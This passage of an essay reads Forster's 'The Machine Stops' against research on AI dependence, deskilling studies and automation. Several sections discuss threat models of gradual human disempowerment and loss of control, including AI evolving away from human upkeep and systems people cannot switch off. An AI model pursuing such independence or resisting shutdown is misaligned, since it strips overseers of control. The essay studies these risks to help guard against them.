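*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) explores a similar condition with a model in which AI systems at first depend on people to restore them. While they do, people can favour the systems that benefit humans, which gives aligned systems an advantage. Natural selection can undermine this arrangement from both sides. AI systems may evolve to depend less on human upkeep. People may stop bothering to choose between systems, since everyone shares the benefits of a careful choice but only those who make it bear the burden, as in Russell's tragedy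 of the commons. The model also allows for an AI population that still does people some good, but too little to prevent their decline. "Let us die" would then describe the outcome accurately even if nobody intended it.

Forster's ending shows that being needed is poor protection. The Machine needs people to repair it, but they no longer know how, so it fails and kills them. An AI system that could repair itself indefinitely would spare people that death, but it would also remove the reason Kuno gives for the Machine keeping them alive. Making AI less reliant on human maintenance therefore reduces the danger of a fatal breakdown, but it may increase the danger that the AI lets people die.

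The Machine also declines, while AI may go on improving. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, notes that Forster mentions only in passing that the Machine evolved new food-tubes and medicine-tubes. It describes the Mending Apparatus as an early image of a machine that maintains itself. If the apparatus had succeeded, the story would have been much closer to gradual disempowerment, but Forster would have needed a different ending. Kuno dies hoping that the people in the ferns will do better because the Machine has stopped, and a system that kept improving would not give survivors that chance.

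Gradual disempowerment also does not require anyone to become weak. People could stay fit, learned and curious and still lose their influence because machines did every job better and more cheaply. Russell's Spartan culture would not help them much, since vigorous people whom nobody needs to employ or tax have no more leverage than people like Vashti. It would help against the collapse in Forster's story. So would the precautions that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends: independent fallback systems, people who keep their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for switching over.

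### Other readings

Outside the research literature, writers have used the story for several arguments about AI. Xing (2026), in *Before the Machine Stops*, a personal blog post, calls it a parable of AI alignment and says this matters more than the story's forecasts of the internet and video calls. Xing describes the Machine as "omniscient", which fits the alignment reading better than it fits Forster's story, where the Machine loses track of its own faults.

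The Cosmos Institute promotes human autonomy in the development of AI. In its essay on the story, the institute's founder fears that people may lose the ability to recognise the threat before they realise what they have lost. He wants readers to take Kuno's spirit into a world that AI mediates, and to make the Machine serve human flourishing. Kuno, by contrast, hopes that nobody will ever start the Machine again, though the narrator's comparison of the Machine to a garment leaves room for machines that people can stop using.

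In *A Century Ago, E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" Predicted*, Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, writes about harm he thinks AI is already doing. He quotes Vashti's belief that the Machine's coarse picture of her son is "good enough" and says people now accept AI output in the same way. He compares the story's lecture on tenth-hand ideas to Google's practice of answering searches with AI summaries. He argues that the summaries take readers away from the writers whose work they draw on, and so drive those writers out of business.

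Solove's essay adds a point to Forster's story, which is that people who need new facts will suffer if nobody can afford to go and find them. Forster's lecturers never need new facts, so they can recycle old lectures about the sea indefinitely. The essay also contains a small example of the problem, since it repeats as fact Vashti's belief that the surface is unlivable.

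## Does relying on machines weaken people as the story says?

One premise of Forster's argument is that people lose abilities when machines take over the work. Researchers have begun to test this in studies, lasting from an hour to a few years, of doctors, pupils and programmers who use AI. Experiments can't test his other premises, that no one will be able to repair the system and that there will be nothing to fall back on. The evidence on those comes from industrial engineering and from how societies already cope with dependence.

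### Doctors without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Four Polish clinics installed such a system at the end of 2021 but used it only on certain dates, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the installation with 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

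The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, which makes the drop alarming but a little hard to believe. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, asks whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months or had only changed their habits. He points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the number rose because Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The analysis adjusts for the patients' age and sex, but not for the doctors' workload.

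A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations at the start and 27.2% at the end, which is not a significant change. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then to 36.3% without it, which is also not significantly different from their starting rate. The result for this second group is weak because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and by then the group had about 17 more months of ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss.

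Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. That looks more like a habit of relaxing than a lost skill, though a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but their study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, grades evidence like the Polish study as a "signal" that needs further testing, which seems right.

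### Learning with the answer to hand

The doctors already had their skills. In Forster's story, the people who understood the Machine died long ago, and Vashti's generation never learned how it worked. Studies of learners are therefore closer to the story than studies of experts.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this research and gives the trial's results. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, but those pupils then did 17% worse than the pupils without AI in an exam taken without AI. The version with hints raised practice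 scores by 127%, with no detectable harm in the exam. The trial covered only four ninety-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging, or working out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

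In the AI group, those who asked the assistant to explain things averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write or fix most of their code averaged under 40%. These were clusters of two to seven people who had chosen how to work, so the better learners may just have asked better questions. In two of the pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. They were paid crowd workers who could presumably have managed without it. This suggests preference more than inability, though Forster's people also begin by preferring the easier way.

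In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some of them could buy hints from a simulated AI. People asked for about twice as many hints when they were cheap. Every group got better at the puzzles, but the group with cheap hints improved least, though that comparison passes only a lenient statistical test. How long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. Scores earned with hints also overestimated how well people would do alone.

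Other trials found improvement instead. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI assessed and coached them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation.

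The most likely explanation for this spread of results is that AI harms learning when it does the part of the work that people learn from. Fan calls this explanation a strong candidate but not established, because researchers have randomised the kind of help people get but never how much thinking they do. If it is right, Forster's premise is too broad, since it would apply to a Machine that picks up your book for you but not to one that makes you try first.

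### From months to centuries

Fan concludes that no existing finding supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. The experiments are small, and most of the large datasets do not record what people can do unaided. One exception is a dataset of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students there spent less time on problems that AI could solve, did worse on supervised tests, and did better on unsupervised ones. This is worrying evidence about students in the last few years, but it is little evidence of how machines affect the human species over centuries.

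For people to become as weak as Vashti, the decline in these results would have to spread to nearly every skill that matters and pass uncorrected from one generation to the next. Children do not inherit their parents' lack of practice, and a school that sees its exam results fall can switch to a chatbot that gives hints. Forster seems to have recognized this problem, since in his story the authorities also kill strong infants, a cause of weakness that no study of AI addresses.

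Correction does depend on somebody noticing the problem, and the Polish study suggests how a decline could go unnoticed, much as it does in Forster's story. In the months after the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so it appeared to help. Before it arrived, they had found them in 28.4% of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit in the same way, by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse. The doubts about workload apply to these figures too. But every study described here needs a comparison group that works without AI. Such groups will be harder to find when everyone has used it since childhood, and Vashti's society has no group left that lives without the Machine.

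*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) suggests why the decline might continue for a long time. Once AI makes better decisions than people do, people who decide for themselves get worse results, so they stop deciding and lose the ability to, even if the AI acts in their best interests. Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot. The comparison is disturbing because a court appoints a guardian for someone who is already incapable, whereas Krook's guardian causes the incapacity. But the argument is theoretical and assumes that people will hand over nearly all their decisions. This assumption most needs evidence.

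### Bainbridge and the Mending Apparatus

Forster's catastrophe could happen if just the few people responsible for repairs were unable to make them, even if everyone else remained capable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how such people can end up unable to do their job in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes.

Designers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they could not automate, mainly watching for trouble and taking over when it comes. Taking over is harder than the old routine job because something has already gone wrong. Yet operators now get less practice at controlling the process and seeing the results, which is how they learn how it behaves. They are also poor at watching for trouble, because even a motivated person can concentrate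 for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of her day might be relying on skills their supervisors had gained by running the process by hand, which the next generation would not have. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training people.

The Mending Apparatus is such a system, and when it fails, nobody has any practice at repairs. Bainbridge also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. Forster's people have only the Book of the Machine, and they pray to it when it doesn't tell them what to do.

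This doesn't prove that automation makes things more dangerous overall. A plant that has one bad accident in fifty years may be much safer than one where tired people make small mistakes every week. Bainbridge argues that the remaining failures will be harder to handle. How much that matters depends on what fails. Having fewer failures that are harder to handle can be acceptable for a factory with good insurance, but it is a bad trade when the machine provides the only air supply.

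Her modest remedies are for operators to practise on simulators or to run the process by hand for a short time each shift. Neither fully prepares them for a fault that nobody foresaw, but either would have given some people in Forster's world experience of repairing something.

### Minds that include their tools

People have long handed work to tools without becoming like Vashti. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. The king may have been right about memory, but writing also let people do mathematics and history that nobody could hold in their head.

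In "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that human minds have always been hybrids of brain and tools. In an earlier paper, he and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. On that view, testing people without their AI and then marking them down is a little like hiding Otto's notebook and calling him forgetful. Clark also notes that after AI programs surpassed the best human players at the board game Go, people began to play more original moves and were not just copying the machines.

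This is a good answer to the claim that relying on tools makes people stupid, and Forster has no reply to it. His Machine gives Vashti several thousand acquaintances and all the music ever recorded, yet she never has an interesting thought, because Forster chose to write her that way. But the Go players still play their own games, so they fit the pattern in the learning experiments.

Clark's view does much less to answer the worry about dependence. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, losing it injures him. A person whose mind extends into a worldwide network can be injured by a fault at a distant power station, and the more the network has added to that person, the worse the injury. A reader who accepts what Clark says about Vashti's mind could therefore find the story's ending more frightening.

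Relying on specialists is just as ordinary. A person who cannot repair a power station is no weaker for it if somebody else can. Forster complains that nobody understands the whole Machine, but nobody understands the whole of a modern economy either. Economies still recover from most breakdowns because people can repair the parts separately and buy from someone else in the meantime. This lack of understanding becomes fatal when there is no other supplier.

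### One Machine or many

In Forster's story, one power station in France supplies the whole world, so there is no other supplier to turn to when it fails. An engineer could fairly object that nobody should build such a system, and that a civilisation with many separate grids, farms and networks would not fail everywhere at once. If one region's system broke down, the others could send help.

The objection works only if the systems are separate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that systems which share models, data or instructions can make the same errors at the same time. Two rival banks or hospitals could look independent but run on the same company's model. A backup has to be independent of whatever has failed, so extra copies of a system don't protect against a fault they all share. They may also make the system harder to stop.

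The same paper acknowledges that people can often switch off a dangerous system, particularly when it runs on known machines with clear boundaries. The harder case is a system that people have the right to switch off but cannot do without. For example, a hospital's managers could not turn off an AI that ran the wards if no one remembered how to run them without it. The paper does not present this loss of control as inevitable.

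The remedies for dependence on a machine are fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed switchovers, but nobody in the story adopts them, for understandable reasons. A fallback looks like waste while the main system works. The respirators were the nearest thing people had to one, and hardly anyone objected when the Committee abolished them. Keeping experts means paying people to practise a job that the Mending Apparatus does better. A rehearsal deliberately inconveniences people, though one night a year without the Machine would have shown a city, with little harm, that it had no other beds. The Polish clinics held such a rehearsal by accident. Nobody would have known that the doctors were finding fewer adenomas on their own if the AI had not been off on some days.

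### Is the story just hostile to machines?

For a long time, critics did not think the story deserved this much attention. Alastair Benn quotes two of them in Engelsberg Ideas. K. W. Gransden called it "the longest and most tedious of the stories" in 1962, and in 1965 Alan Wilde found it "too schematic", too fanciful and too didactic. Benn replies that Forster never hides that the story is fanciful. It opens by asking readers to imagine a room "if you can", and the narrator calls it a meditation.

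That answers Wilde's complaint about fancy better than his complaint about the scheme. Forster leaves out any engineer who understands the whole Machine and any backup source of air, as a philosopher might in a thought experiment. This makes the logic clear, but it also limits the conclusion to societies that lack both. Gransden's boredom is a matter of taste and doesn't affect the argument.

Charles Elkins titled his 1983 essay "E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops': Liberal-Humanist Hostility to Technology", and much in the story supports that political charge. No character tries to mend anything. Forster's alternatives to the Machine are hills, ferns and a kiss between mother and son. Benn quotes him as saying in 1930 that "two people pulling each other into salvation" was the only theme he found worthwhile. That may be enough for Vashti and Kuno, but it doesn't help anyone who has to keep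 the air moving for millions of people.

Kuno is less hostile to the Machine at the start of the story than at the end. In his first conversation with Vashti, he says that the people who built the Machine were "great men, but men", and that it "is much, but it is not everything". He objects to worshipping it and to letting it replace a visit.

Elkins's charge therefore fits the story's ending better than its argument. An engineer who loves machines could accept all of Forster's premises about lost skills, divided knowledge and a single network, and conclude that the Machine needed a second power station and people needed better training. Forster would probably have hated that conclusion, but his alternative has not lasted as well as his warning. Even Benn, who admires the story, thinks modern readers find the hills of Wessex less suggestive than the Machine.
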